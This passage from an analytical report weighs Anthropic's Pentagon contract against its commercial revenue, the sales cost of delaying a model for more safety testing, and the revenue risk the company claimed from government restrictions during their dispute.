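By the third quarter, Anthropic was earning the Pentagon's maximum of $200 million about every 26 hours. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, found only one Anthropic contract in the government's public spending database, a State Department award of $18,960. That figure leaves out agencies' use of Claude through cloud companies and defence contractors, as well as any secret spending. Still, even ten times the Pentagon's maximum would have been only 1.5% of third-quarter revenue.

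Commercial customers give a developer a much stronger reason to hurry than a government contract does. If a new model would raise Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 10%, delaying it by 30 days for more tests would cost about $550 million in sales, nearly three times the total value of the two-year agreement.

Refusing the government could cost a developer far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because companies that sell to the government might stop using Claude in their own work. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns about the designation. A $3 billion loss would have been more than a fifth of Anthropic's annual sales, which were running at about $14 billion in February. A developer could give up a $200 million contract fairly easily,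 but it would think much harder before risking a loss of that size. So far the government has made this threat over limits on how a model can be used, and no public case shows officials making it because a developer wanted more time for tests.

Anthropic's results also show little sign of the feared losses. Lin's injunction blocked many of the restrictions from late March, and the company's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters. Revenue might have risen faster without the dispute, though thezvi attributes the slower growth in those months mainly to stronger rival models and complaints about Anthropic's own models. Anthropic still warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

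Some people sided with Anthropic. Harris and Cho note that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and that some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.
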